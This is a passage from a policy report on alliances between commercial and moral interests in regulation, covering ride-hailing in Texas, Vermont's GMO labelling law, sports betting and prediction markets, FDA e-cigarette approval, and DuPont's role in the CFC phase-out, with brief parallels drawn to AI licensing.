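The companies then turned to the state. The Texas Legislature's *TX HB100* (2017), a bill with 62 Republican and 12 Democratic sponsors, passed the state Senate on 17 May, and Governor Greg Abbott signed it on 29 May. It made the regulation of ride-hailing "an exclusive power and function of this state", as quoted by Courthouse News. Companies now needed a state permit, which cost $5,000 a year, and cities could no longer ask drivers for fingerprints. Uber and Lyft returned to Austin the day Abbott signed the bill, according to The Texas Tribune. The law also allowed one or both of them to return to Houston, Corpus Christi and Galveston, Auto Rental News reported.

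The new fee is a fixed cost, which large companies bear more easily than start-ups, but Uber and Lyft gained far more from uniform rules across Texas.

By early 2016, advocates had plenty of warning that the companies would resist fingerprinting. The Institute for Justice (2016) noted that Lyft had already left Houston over it and Uber was threatening to, while people in Atlanta, Boston, Los Angeles and San Francisco were pushing for similar checks. The companies spent so much in Austin because they were defending their business in many cities. Reason (2017) counted 40 other states that already regulated ride-hailing at some level when Texas acted. Only about one Texan in thirty lived in Austin, so a local majority had little influence at the state capitol, and 500 small donors could hardly pay for a second campaign there.

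The city's best chance to bargain probably came right after the vote. Mayor Steve Adler invited the companies to negotiate, and according to the Austin Monitor (2016), their first statements suggested that they were also willing. But the two sides did not reach a settlement that could have kept the issue out of the legislative session that opened in January 2017. The companies had little reason to compromise if they expected the legislature to give them everything they wanted.

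### Vermont's food labels

Vermont's Act 120, passed in 2014, took effect on 1 July 2016. It required a label on packaged food if genetically engineered material made up more than 0.9% of the total weight, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. Its stated purposes included protecting public health, the environment and religious practices, and reducing confusion among shoppers.

The alliance behind labelling genetically engineered food was broader than Austin's. The National Provisioner, a trade magazine for the meat industry, listed its members as the organic food industry, anti-biotechnology activists and some consumer groups. They had pressed for federal labelling for more than a decade without success. Organic standards in the United States prohibit genetically engineered ingredients, so the label would appear only on products that compete with organic ones.

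Organic companies do not seem to have written the exemptions, though. Vermont's Act 120 left out restaurant food, alcohol, meat, milk and eggs. An organic dairy would have wanted a label on milk from cows that ate engineered feed, and Gary Hirshberg, one of the best-known campaigners, had co-founded the organic yoghurt company Stonyfield. Economic theory predicts exemptions for the partner industry's own products, but Vermont's exemptions helped that industry's competitors.

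Food manufacturers challenged Act 120 in court and also turned to Congress. On 30 June, the day before the act took effect, the agricultural lawyer Kristine Tidgren predicted in *Vermont Driving Push for Federal GMO Labeling Law* that a federal law would displace it by the end of the year. The Senate passed one on 7 July by 63 votes to 30 (Morgan Lewis, *One Step Closer to a National GMO Labeling Law*, 2016), the House followed a week later, and President Obama signed it on 29 July. The Vermont Attorney General's *GE Food Labeling Rule* (2020) gives 2 August as the date the state stopped enforcing its own law. The grace period for shops to sell off unlabelled stock had been due to run until January 2017.

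The federal law also required disclosure, but it let manufacturers choose between text, a symbol and an electronic code that shoppers scan with a phone. Advocates complained to VTDigger (2016) that a code is useless to anyone without a smartphone and a signal. The Department of Agriculture had two years to write the rules, and food makers would then have at least another year, so the first compulsory labels were due in mid-2019 at the earliest. The law firm Keller and Heckman's *President Obama Signs S. 764 into Law* found two preemption clauses in the law. They ended Vermont's Act 120 and the state's 2004 law on labelling engineered seeds, as well as laws in Alaska, Connecticut and Maine that had not yet taken effect.

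Whether this was a defeat depends on what the advocates wanted. Vermont has about 0.2% of the American population, while the federal law covered the whole country and gave the campaigners the mandate that Congress and two federal agencies had refused them for years. Hirshberg pointed out, in remarks carried by World Grain, that shoppers were already seeing disclosures on many familiar foods because companies had prepared for Vermont's deadline. But the states lost the power to require anything better, which removed the pressure that had produced the federal law.

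The weak label probably hurt consumer groups more than organic companies. Organic companies can print "organic" on their products whatever the law requires of their rivals, but shoppers who want to know about non-organic food depend on the label.

Tidgren's forecast shows that the federal override was foreseeable. Manufacturers that sell nationally had to change their packaging, or keep separate stock, for one of the smallest states, and other states had similar laws waiting. Such companies will often accept a mild national rule to escape several strict local ones. State AI laws now face the same risk. Advocates who pass a state law of this kind can expect Congress to take an interest, and they need to decide in advance which federal terms they would accept. Vermont's advocates had two weeks between the start of enforcement and the final vote in Congress.

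### Betting on sport and gambling online

In 1992 Congress barred states from authorising or licensing betting on sport. The professional leagues and the National Collegiate Athletic Association, which runs college sport, had long opposed legal betting, partly because gamblers had corrupted games. Other supporters of the ban worried about addiction among young people. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018) sets out this history. Congress exempted four states that already allowed some form of sports betting, including Nevada, whose casinos kept a business that casinos elsewhere could not enter. New Jersey had a year to legalise betting in Atlantic City but did not.

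About twenty years later New Jersey moved to legalise sports betting, and the leagues sued to stop it. On 14 May 2018 the Supreme Court ruled for the state by six votes to three, because Congress may not order a state to keep a prohibition. The Court also struck down the rest of the act, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association*. Congress could have banned sports betting directly, but the federal government would then have had to enforce the ban.

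The drafters should have anticipated this, because the court had applied the same principle against a federal law on radioactive waste in June 1992, four months before the sports betting act became law.

The act was losing commercial support before it was struck down. When it was 25 years old, the American Gaming Association, the main trade group for casinos, announced a campaign for repeal with organisations of attorneys general and police. They argued that the ban had fuelled a $150 billion illegal market, according to WHYY's *Casino industry ramps up effort to repeal sports betting ban*. This coalition also combined commercial and safety interests, but it used the safety argument to oppose a restriction.

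The leagues were less opposed to legal betting than their lawsuit suggested. Adam Silver, the commissioner of the National Basketball Association, publicly called for legal, regulated betting in November 2014, while his league was still suing New Jersey. The association signed the casino company MGM Resorts as its betting partner within three months of the ruling, and other leagues made similar deals. By 2023 the leagues and two broadcasters had formed a group to promote responsible betting advertisements, Front Office Sports reported. The American Gaming Association estimated that 50.4 million American adults bet on that year's Super Bowl.

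Sports leagues sincerely opposed betting because fixed matches threaten their business. Once betting was legal, they could protect the honesty of their games through data-sharing and monitoring, and also earn sponsorship money. Advocates worried about addiction had no comparable way to address their concern.

#### The fantasy-sports exemption

The second federal limit, the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006, barred online gambling businesses from accepting money for illegal bets. Senate Majority Leader Bill Frist attached it to a port-security bill on the last day before the election break. Kane (2006), in *Internet Gambling Banned*, reports that the bill passed the House 409 to 2 and the Senate by unanimous consent. Those votes are weak evidence of support for the gambling clauses, since hardly anyone wanted to vote against port security a few weeks before an election.

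The National Football League was perhaps the act's strongest backer among the sports leagues. The lobbying firm Covington and Burling billed the league $700,000 in 2005 for a former Frist aide who worked on internet gambling and steroids, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fantasy football business is no gamble to NFL*. The act exempted fantasy sports, in which players assemble imaginary teams and score points from real athletes' performances. The league had its own fantasy football business, so its lobbying may have won the exemption.

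The record does not support this. Legal Sports Report, a gambling news site, found that Senator Richard Bryan of Nevada had offered an exemption in much the same terms on 22 July 1998. The Hill's *How the daily fantasy sports industry was born* quotes a person familiar with the negotiations, who described the football league's position as "acquiescence, not support". Successive bills had added exemptions since the 1990s, and groups that had none, such as the National Indian Gaming Association, asked for their own. Legal Sports Report's *Legislative Sausage Making* follows this process through several Congresses.

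In 1998 fantasy sport was mostly a hobby for friends, played over a whole season. FanDuel took its first paying customer in June 2009. It and its rival DraftKings ran contests that finished within a day and paid cash prizes. Jim Leach, the former congressman who drafted the 2006 act, told the Associated Press in 2015 that it was "sheer chutzpah" for the companies to cite his law as proof that they were legal. He said Congress had no idea that fantasy sport would turn into daily betting (PBS, 2015).

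The campaign group Stop Predatory Gambling had also missed the danger. Its *UIGEA 2006 Fact Sheet* (2012) listed the fantasy-sports carve-out as a myth, stating that the act did not allow gambling on fantasy sports. By then FanDuel had been taking money for three years.

Nobody could have predicted FanDuel in 1998, but a careful reader could have noticed that the fantasy sports exemption depended on a game's format and didn't limit how often people could play or how much they could stake, which is what matters for addiction. A minimum contest length or a cap on entry fees would have protected the hobby and kept out daily contests. Advocates had eight years between the first draft and the final vote to ask for one, and fantasy players had little reason to object.

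### Casinos, tribes and prediction markets

The newest dispute is over prediction markets such as Kalshi, where customers buy contracts that pay out if a particular event happens, for example if a team wins a game. Kalshi argues that these contracts are "swaps", a kind of financial derivative, and that only the federal Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) may regulate them. If Kalshi is right, it needs no state gambling licence and can operate in states where sports betting is illegal.

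Prediction markets face a broad mix of opponents. The American Gaming Association, several tribal gaming associations, Major League Baseball and the National Council on Problem Gambling all wrote to the CFTC in early 2025. The casino and tribal associations have often fought each other, for example over a California ballot measure in 2022, but Legal Sports Report's *Sports Predictions Unite Gaming Interests In Appeal To Congress* describes a joint letter against sports contracts. Trade unions joined them in writing to the Senate in June 2026, according to The Defiant, and together they blamed prediction markets for the largest expansion of gambling in American history. The companies dispute the American Gaming Association's estimate that states had lost $1 billion in tax. In Congress, the Republicans withholding support from prediction markets came from states with casino or tribal gambling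 and from states that ban gambling altogether, according to an article posted by Senator Hyde-Smith's office. These two groups of states closely match the commercial and moral interests in Yandle's theory.

The coalition had already lost its largest online members. FanDuel and DraftKings, which together took 71% of sports betting revenue in the states that publish figures, both left the American Gaming Association in November 2025. Legal Sports Report's *Predictions Ambitions Lead DraftKings, FanDuel Away From AGA* explains that FanDuel was about to sell sports predictions in states without legal online betting. Bloomberg Government's *FanDuel, DraftKings Leave Nevada Over Predictions Markets Bets* (2025) reported that FanDuel's parent company gave up its Nevada licence that month and DraftKings withdrew its applications there. The sports retailer and betting company Fanatics left the association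 in December. CryptoSlate's *How a disputed $1 billion claim became a powerful weapon* calls the remaining members a "thinning coalition" of land-based casinos and tribal operators.

FanDuel and DraftKings grew by relying on the federal exemption for fantasy sports, which helped them reach customers in states where betting was illegal. Prediction markets offered the same opportunity. An advocate who checked the companies' history in 2024 could have guessed that they would defend state licensing only until federal law gave them another way to reach customers.

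Physical casinos have more to lose by entering prediction markets. MGM declined to enter, and executives at an industry conference warned that doing so could endanger operators' licences (ReadWrite, *Prediction Markets Face Casino License Concerns*, 2026). Tribes are even more tied to place, because their gaming rights belong to particular land. In testimony to a House committee, Bean (2026) accused the CFTC's chairman of a campaign to usurp state authority and argued that prediction markets trampled on the sovereignty of tribes as well as states. Partners who cannot easily move into the restricted business are steadier allies, even if they are no more sincere.

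#### Courts and regulators in late 2026

The states did well in court in the second half of 2026. In August the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled for Nevada that Kalshi's sports contracts are gambling, according to CBS News' *Court hands U.S. states a win* (2026), and in September it sided with two Californian tribes. In October the Sixth Circuit appeals court let Tennessee and Ohio apply their gambling laws, as ReadWrite's *Kalshi Prediction Markets Face State Gambling Laws* (2026) reported. New Jersey had lost its case and asked the Supreme Court to hear it. Ohio led 39 states and the District of Columbia in support, joined by a tribe and the National Football League, as Antonina Tupikova (2026) described in *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*. The league has now lobbied against online gambling, made money from betting partners, and sided with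 the states against a rival form of betting.

The federal government has been moving the other way. On 26 October the CFTC sued Utah to stop it enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi, and a day later Utah prosecutors charged the company and its two founders with felonies, according to law professor Steve Vladeck's *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess* (2026). Earlier that month the commission had exempted licensed sportsbooks from its definition of a swap and proposed to add event contracts to it, as Tupikova (2026) reported in *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition*. The exemption protects the incumbents from one risk of Kalshi's legal theory, that their ordinary bets might also count as swaps.

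On 4 December the commission replaced its old ban on gaming contracts with a rule that allows most contracts on professional and college games but still forbids those on injuries, referees' decisions and school sport. The rule takes effect 60 days after publication, but Kalshi is already using it to argue that part of Nevada's victory is moot, according to *Kalshi attorney argues CFTC final rule makes Ninth Circuit ruling moot* (Sieroty, 2026). In November, Americans traded $18.8 billion in sports contracts, slightly more than the roughly $18.1 billion they staked with online sportsbooks. As the litigation continues, prediction markets gain customers, and more companies acquire an interest in keeping them legal.

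Senator Ted Cruz plans a bill to return sports contracts to state control (Tupikova, 2026, *Cruz Plans Bill for State Control of Sports Prediction Markets*). President Trump, whose media company has launched its own prediction market, has called it "critically important" for the CFTC to keep exclusive authority.

The coalition's members also disagree about what winning would mean. Gambling Is Not Investing, a group led by the former White House chief of staff Mick Mulvaney that includes Moms for America, isn't seeking to prohibit prediction markets, according to Front Office Sports (2026). Stop Predatory Gambling and Texans Against Gambling want much more. In their own Supreme Court brief, they ask the justices to reconsider part of the 2018 decision that opened the way to state-licensed betting, according to The Baptist Paper's *Gambling opponents take aim at prediction markets* (2026).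 That would hurt casinos and tribes that run sportsbooks. If the states win on the casinos' terms, state-licensed betting apps will remain and have one less competitor.

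## E-cigarette approval rules backed by cigarette makers

Casinos want prediction markets to need the same state licences that they hold. Cigarette companies had a similar interest in regulating e-cigarettes, which at first needed no approval. An e-cigarette, or vape, heats a liquid, usually containing nicotine, into a vapour that the user inhales, without burning tobacco. In 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) brought e-cigarettes under a law that forbids the sale of new tobacco products without the agency's approval. This approval requirement is probably the closest precedent for the licensing of AI models that some frontier developers have requested.

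### The 2016 rule and the premarket application

Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act in 2009. It applied at first to cigarettes and a few other products, but the FDA could extend it by issuing a rule that "deemed" other products to be tobacco products. The agency published such a rule on 10 May 2016, covering e-cigarettes, nicotine pouches, cigars and pipe tobacco.

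The act treats a product as new if it was not on sale in the United States on 15 February 2007. Cigarettes sold before then need no approval, and a later cigarette can qualify by being "substantially equivalent" to an old one. No e-cigarettes were on the market before 2007, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), a lawsuit by seven health organisations against the FDA. E-cigarette makers therefore typically need a full application. The cut-off date gave easier terms to cigarettes, the more dangerous product.

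In a premarket tobacco product application, the manufacturer must show that selling the product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA weighs the chance that smokers will quit against the chance that people who use no tobacco will start. The manufacturer submits its health studies, a list of ingredients, a description of its manufacturing process, and the labels. Reviewers now also expect estimates of lifetime cancer risk and, for flavoured products, evidence that adults benefit.

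FDA staff first check an application's format, then whether it has enough information to review, and then the science. In Helix Innovations' *Complaint* (2026), two subsidiaries of Altria, the parent company of the largest American cigarette maker, said the FDA took 179 days to complete the first check and turn away applications for nicotine pouches over one outdated form.

The FDA estimated in 2016 that an average application would cost about $130,000 for a liquid and $470,000 for a device. Each flavour and strength is a separate product, so a vape shop that mixed 40 of its own liquids would have had to pay about $5 million to apply for them all. A cigarette company could spread the same cost over millions of sales.

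Companies were supposed to apply by 2018, but in 2017 the FDA postponed the deadline for e-cigarettes to 2022 and let existing products stay on sale in the meantime. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other health groups sued. A federal judge struck down the postponement in 2019, and the court set a new deadline of 9 September 2020. Manufacturers filed over 25 million applications in 2020 and 2021, up from just over a thousand in the previous two years, according to *Tobacco Products*, a 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office. Reviews took 507 days on average, although the act allows 180, and almost 132,000 of the applications from 2020 and 2021 were still pending at the end of 2025.

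In March 2026, more than 6,000 types of e-cigarette were on sale in the United States, but the FDA had approved only 39, according to a GAO podcast (GAO 2026). All 39 were tobacco or menthol flavoured and belonged to R.J. Reynolds, Altria's NJOY, Japan Tobacco's Logic, or Juul. The first fruit flavours came on 5 May, when the FDA authorised four products from a smaller company, Glas (FDA 2026).

### Supporters of regulation

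Health groups used the public comment period to urge the FDA to regulate e-cigarettes. *E-Cigarette Regulation*, a post on the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, Notice & Comment, lists problems they could point to, including rising use by teenagers, contaminated liquids, wrong labels, nicotine poisoning and exploding devices.

E-cigarettes threatened Altria and Reynolds, the two largest American cigarette companies, but both had begun selling their own. *Bootleggers, Baptists, and E-Cigs* (Adler, Meiners and colleagues, 2015) reports that Altria urged the FDA to regulate every tobacco product not yet covered by the law and to require premarket review of each. Reynolds, which sold only sealed devices, also supported FDA authority and asked the agency to ban refillable ones, which it said posed "unique public health risks". GlaxoSmithKline, which made nicotine gum and patches, told the FDA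 that there was no proof that e-cigarettes helped smokers quit, and wanted them to face the same advertising limits as cigarettes.

### The argument that the rule protects cigarettes

Yandle and three co-authors applied his bootleggers-and-Baptists theory to e-cigarettes in *Baptists, Bootleggers, and E-Cigarettes* (Adler, Morriss and colleagues, 2016). They argued that cigarette companies, drug makers and state governments, with help from anti-smoking groups, were all supporting regulation that would suppress a competitor.

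The history of these rules begins with the Master Settlement Agreement of 1998, in which the four largest cigarette companies promised the states $206 billion to end lawsuits over the cost of treating smokers. Each company's payments depended on its market share, so a company that cut prices to win customers would owe more. The states passed laws making companies outside the agreement pay at least as much as they would have owed by joining. The four companies, which had about 99% of sales, raised prices by more than the payments required. Smoking fell, which satisfied the health groups, and the companies earned record profits.

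E-cigarettes threatened this arrangement, because many small companies sold them and most states did not tax them. Eighteen states and the District of Columbia had borrowed against their future settlement payments, with $94 billion of these bonds outstanding in 2014. If smokers switched to vaping, the states would lose tax revenue and the bondholders might not get paid on time. Adler and colleagues concluded that strict regulation could harm public health by keeping smokers from a less dangerous product.

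The 2015 article disclosed that NJOY, then a major independent e-cigarette company, had paid its four authors for a study of the e-cigarette market. It stated that NJOY had no control over their analysis. The payment is a reason to check their evidence carefully, but most of that evidence concerns agreements and public comments that anyone can look up.

NJOY's later history complicates both sides' arguments. The FDA authorised its Ace device in April 2022, so a company outside the cigarette industry could get through the process. But Altria bought NJOY the following year, probably in part because NJOY held one of the few authorisations.

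### The reply to Adler and colleagues

Notice & Comment published its reply soon after the FDA issued the final rule. It conceded that the 1998 settlement had brought health groups and cigarette companies together, and that Altria had helped negotiate the 2009 act, hoping to secure its lead and make it harder for new competitors to enter. But on e-cigarettes, it argued that Adler and colleagues had "let their theory get out ahead of the facts".

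When Congress wrote the premarket requirement in 2009, hardly anyone was thinking about e-cigarettes, which the FDA was then trying to restrict as drugs and medical devices. A federal appeals court later ruled that the agency would have to use the tobacco law. The FDA then had to either leave e-cigarettes unregulated or apply the whole act to them. Premarket review applies automatically to any product the agency deems to be tobacco, so no company needed to lobby for it.

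The two sides also disagree about what the companies told the FDA. The reply's author knew of no tobacco industry comments in favour of regulating e-cigarettes, except some on child safety, and dismissed the request to ban refillable devices as cynical. This is hard to reconcile with the account that Altria urged premarket review for everything.

Both may be partly right, if Altria supported FDA authority in general but wanted easier terms for e-cigarettes. *The New York Times* reported in September 2016 that Altria had drafted a bill to exempt e-cigarettes already on sale from having to apply for approval, and that a congressman had introduced it almost word for word. The bill would have protected Altria's own brands as well as the vape shops it was supposedly trying to crush. Only later arrivals, the easiest rivals to exclude, would have faced the full requirements.

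The charge that cigarette companies captured the 2016 rule does not meet the strict standard of proof that Carpenter and Moss proposed. The companies had a motive, and the rule suited them in some respects, but the FDA would very likely have issued it anyway. The reply is weaker against the claim about the rule's effects. Altria had backed a law that made it hard to sell any new tobacco product, and such a law also restricts safer products that its drafters did not foresee. Safety advocates who support a broad licensing law should consider how it would affect a less dangerous substitute that arrives later.

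### The illegal market and the state registries

An approval requirement protects approved companies only if the others obey it. Burr (2026), a former senator who chairs the industry group Regulate Smarter, estimated in *Adult smokers deserve legal choices. The FDA is blocking them* that 86% of e-cigarettes in America are illicit. British American Tobacco (BAT), which owns Reynolds, has estimated that unauthorised disposable vapes hold about 70% of the American market it reports on. Both benefit from a high figure, which strengthens the case for acting against their rivals and for approving their own products faster. But whatever the exact share of sales, most types of e-cigarette on the market are illegal, since 6,000 are on sale and only 39 are approved.

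Enforcement moved young people from cartridge e-cigarettes to disposables. In 2020 the FDA prioritised removing flavoured cartridge e-cigarettes, and it later recorded a tenfold increase in high school students' use of flavoured disposables. Manufacturers also began using synthetic nicotine, which does not come from tobacco, and argued that the act did not cover it. Congress extended the act to synthetic nicotine in 2022. In a 2025 national survey, 66.3% of students who vaped mostly used disposables, and 12% mostly used pods or cartridges.

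The gap in the 2020 policy helped Reynolds's illegal rivals, because they sold disposables and Reynolds sold cartridges. The exemptions in Vermont's labelling law also helped competitors of the commercial partner in that case.

The number of students who vape fell from a peak of more than five million in 2019 to about 1.6 million in 2024, according to the government's National Youth Tobacco Survey. The approval rule may have caused some of the decline, but Congress also raised the age for buying tobacco to 21 in December 2019, and many schools closed a few months later because of the pandemic.

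Altria and Reynolds took their complaint about illegal rivals to state legislatures and promoted registry laws, under which the state keeps a list of the e-cigarettes that shops may sell. A manufacturer can usually get a product listed by showing that the FDA has authorised it, or that the company applied by the September 2020 deadline and is still waiting for a decision. State inspectors then remove all other e-cigarettes from shops, which eliminates the companies' competitors at public expense.

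These laws are the clearest example of a business partner helping to enforce a restriction against other companies. Their benefit to young people is doubtful, since a review by the American Heart Association found no clear fall in the products that young people use. The laws are also looser than federal law for companies that applied in time. Bret Koplow, acting director of the FDA's tobacco centre, told a conference in March 2026 that a pending application did not justify selling a product, and that state laws allowing it were "inconsistent" with federal law.

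### Whether vapers go back to cigarettes

If people return to smoking when e-cigarettes become scarce, an approval rule can harm public health even when everyone obeys it. Smoking and secondhand smoke kill more than 480,000 Americans a year, so a small increase in smoking could do more harm than a large reduction in vaping prevents.

The 2016 reply cast doubt on whether e-cigarettes replace cigarettes at all, because most smokers who take up vaping continue to smoke. The evidence has since improved. R Street Institute's *Making It Easier to Leave Cigarettes Behind* reports that a 2026 review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical research, found strong evidence that nicotine e-cigarettes help more people quit for at least six months than patches or gum do. Evidence on long-term harm is less clear. The institute favours wider access to lower-risk products, but it is summarising a respected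 review. The reply's observation may still hold, because e-cigarettes can work better than patches and still fail most people who try them.

Trials of quitting smoking cannot show what people do when a government restricts e-cigarettes, so researchers compare places with and without restrictions. Abigail Friedman, a health economist at Yale, studied San Francisco, which banned the sale of flavoured tobacco and vapes in 2018. She reported in 2021 that high school students' odds of smoking had more than doubled relative to the trend in other school districts. Jessica Liu and colleagues objected that the San Francisco survey took place in late 2018, before the city began enforcing the ban. This is a serious problem for the study, since students could presumably still buy flavoured products.

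Friedman and other economists later studied shops' sales records from many states and cities that had restricted flavours. They found that shops sold about 12 more cigarettes for each e-cigarette pod not sold because of the restrictions. The records leave out specialist vape shops and websites, so some vapers may have bought there instead, but that would not explain the rise in cigarette sales. On present evidence, some switching back to cigarettes is likely, but its extent is uncertain.

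These studies all concern limits on flavours. The federal approval rule has probably pushed fewer people back to smoking than they would suggest, because enforcement has been so weak that vapers could easily find illegal products. Weak enforcement also reduced whatever protection the rule gave teenagers.

### Reynolds and Altria turn against the process

In 2025 Reynolds announced that it would sell a new e-cigarette, Vuse One, without authorisation. Altria's subsidiary Helix announced the same for some of its nicotine pouches, small sachets that users place between the gum and the lip. Both companies had applications pending. Health groups protested to the FDA in September. The agency replied in October that it had sent Reynolds a letter repeating that selling Vuse One would be illegal, and similar letters to shops advertising it.

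The change makes commercial sense because Reynolds and Altria were paying for applications and waiting years for decisions, while sellers of illegal disposables avoided those costs and offered more flavours.

The FDA reversed its position seven months later. On 6 May 2026 the agency still said on its website that it had no broad policy of tolerating unauthorised products, according to Regulatory Oversight's *New FDA Guidance Clarifies Enforcement Discretion Policy* (2026), a law firm's commentary. Two days later it adopted such a policy in *Enforcement Priorities for Certain New Tobacco Products Marketed Without Premarket Authorization* (2026).

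Under this policy, the FDA generally will not prioritise action against a vape or pouch whose application has passed the first two checks, even if the scientific review is unfinished. For vapes with flavours other than tobacco, the agency must also have found that the application includes the necessary data. Products with cartoon characters, or that look like toys or phones, do not qualify. The FDA still describes all unauthorised products as illegal and reserves the right to act against any of them.

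Some of the officials responsible for enforcement learned of the policy only the night before its release, according to the Associated Press article *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026). The FDA published it without inviting public comment, after industry lobbyists close to the White House had complained for months about the agency's commissioner, Marty Makary, who resigned soon afterwards. The approval requirement is still law, but the policy came less than five years after the last court-ordered grace period for unapproved e-cigarettes ended.

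The health groups that had wanted the rule went back to court on 14 July. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and its fellow plaintiffs argue that the FDA has replaced review before sale with review after sale. They point out that the 2017 postponement preceded what the commissioner at the time called an "epidemic-level rise" in youth vaping.

Another court meanwhile weakened the FDA's case against flavours. The agency had denied applications when companies could not show that their flavoured vapes helped adult smokers more than tobacco-flavoured ones did. On 19 August a federal appeals court ruled that the FDA should have put this standard through public rulemaking, according to LAW.co's *Vertigo Vapor, L.L.C. v. FDA* (2026). Anderson's *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule* (2026) reported that the ruling overturned denials for more than 1.2 million products. The fruit flavours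 that the FDA approved in May might not have met the standard either. They were not significantly better than tobacco flavours, according to an agency memo that ABC News' *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (2026) reported in June.

On 2 September Altria's companies Helix Innovations and NJOY asked a Texas court to strike down the FDA's 2021 rule on the content and handling of applications. Subsidiaries of Reynolds then sought to join them, according to Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule*. Altria's companies say they still want a premarket review with high standards, and they can cite Altria's comments from December 2019, which already warned of indefinite delays. One batch of Helix's pouches has awaited a decision since May 2020.

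The remedy they ask for is less even-handed. They want a faster process for everyone, but they also want the court to stop the FDA from enforcing the approval requirement against Helix and NJOY products whose applications have been pending for more than 180 days. The order would not protect their competitors' products in this way, and a company without a pending application would still be selling illegally.

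Late that month the FDA announced that it would reconsider how it approves nicotine products. Burr's group called this "an encouraging and long-overdue course correction" (Reason, *The FDA promises to streamline the dauntingly complex rules*, 2026). In October, critics of vaping accused Reynolds of marketing to children after one of its subsidiaries promoted fruit-flavoured pods with colourful, scented mailers (Lim, *Vape critics accuse RJ Reynolds of marketing to kids*, 2026).

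## Measured effects of limits on ozone-depleting chemicals, nuclear power and short-term rentals

Cigarette companies helped to regulate e-cigarettes, which are less harmful than cigarettes. In some other alliances, the business partner sells something safer than the product it helps to restrict. Researchers can measure the effects of three restrictions that sent customers towards a rival product: the international limits on ozone-depleting chemicals, Germany's closure of nuclear power stations, and New York City's registration law for short-term rentals. Ozone-depleting chemicals were an established product, not a new technology, but their largest producer came to support the limits.

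### DuPont's change of side

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once the standard coolant in refrigerators and air conditioners, and manufacturers also used them in aerosol sprays, foam and electronics cleaning. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts. In *There's Money in the Air* (1997), Maxwell and Briscoe put the American company DuPont's share of CFC production capacity at more than half of the US total and nearly a quarter of the world's.

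DuPont promised in 1975 to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. That year a trade magazine quoted DuPont's chairman calling the ozone theory "a science fiction tale", according to *Du Pont*, a hostile case study by Greenpeace.

Aerosol companies were the first to give up CFCs. SC Johnson, which makes household products, announced in 1975 that it would stop using them, and other large companies followed. Almost every American company had switched before the government banned non-essential aerosol uses in 1978 (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*). The replacements were much cheaper. Most of Europe kept using CFCs, and DuPont and other US producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the American ban. They had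 too many factories for the remaining demand, and the price of CFCs did not rise in real terms for more than a decade.

In 1980 DuPont helped organise a lobby against further rules on CFCs. Scientists then lowered their forecasts of ozone loss, and the company stopped paying for research on substitutes. In 1985 British scientists reported a seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont and the lobby backed international limits in September 1986. A year later 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50% cut in CFC production by 2000. In March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

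### Science, American law or profit

DuPont credited science for its decision to phase out CFCs. Its researchers Joe Steed and Mac McFarland had concluded in 1986 that continued growth in CFC production would significantly reduce ozone. In March 1988 an international panel, with McFarland as its only industry member, reported ozone losses of 1.7 to 3% over the Northern Hemisphere. DuPont's managers decided on the phase-out within a week, and one of them later told Congress that nobody had discussed its financial effect that week. The timeline in *Additional Dates of Interest* supports part of this account, since it shows that DuPont's chairman had refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs only three weeks before the announcement.

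Scientific evidence is a weaker explanation for the company's shift in 1986, because researchers were still debating whether CFCs had caused the ozone hole. Strong evidence from research aircraft arrived just after governments signed the treaty.

Environmental lawyers emphasize the role of American law. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that CFCs leaking from refrigerators and other products were a danger, which obliged it to act. When it did not, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) sued and won a settlement that required a decision on domestic production by 1986, according to NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*. NRDC has an interest in emphasizing its own lawsuit, but Maxwell and Briscoe also found that Steed and the lobby's director thought strict domestic rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. DuPont had already lost sales to European producers because of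 one American ban, and its support for the treaty depended on assurances that they would not gain an advantage again.

The profit explanation is that producers expected to earn more from the substitutes than from CFCs. CFCs were a cheap bulk product with thin margins, while the substitutes were harder to make and few companies could make them. Producers expected to sell them at five to ten times the price of the main CFCs. According to Andersen and colleagues, a team of experts convened by the EPA estimated in 1987 that they would cost only three to five times as much as CFCs, which then sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram. A kilogram that had sold for $1.50 would therefore be replaced by one that cost $4.50 to $7.50 to make and sold for $7.50 to $15. Customers would hardly notice, since the coolant was a small part of the price of a refrigerator. But nobody would pay five times as much while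 CFCs were still on sale, so the new market depended on government limits.

Some sceptics went further and claimed the producers had invented the ozone problem to sell substitutes once their patents ran out. The aircraft measurements refute this. DuPont had also abandoned its research on substitutes a few years earlier, and its officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that the patents played no part. In March 1988 the company still thought replacements for key uses were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*, and it faced intense competition to develop them.

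The threat of American rules best explains why DuPont gave way when it did, in 1986, and the expected profits made that decision much easier. New evidence probably explains why the company went beyond the treaty in 1988, although by then it had a commercial reason to hurry its customers along. An analyst quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* thought a full phase-out would be good business. Maxwell and Briscoe concluded that the treaty needed political pressure, science and commercial incentives together.

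### Bargaining with DuPont after 1986

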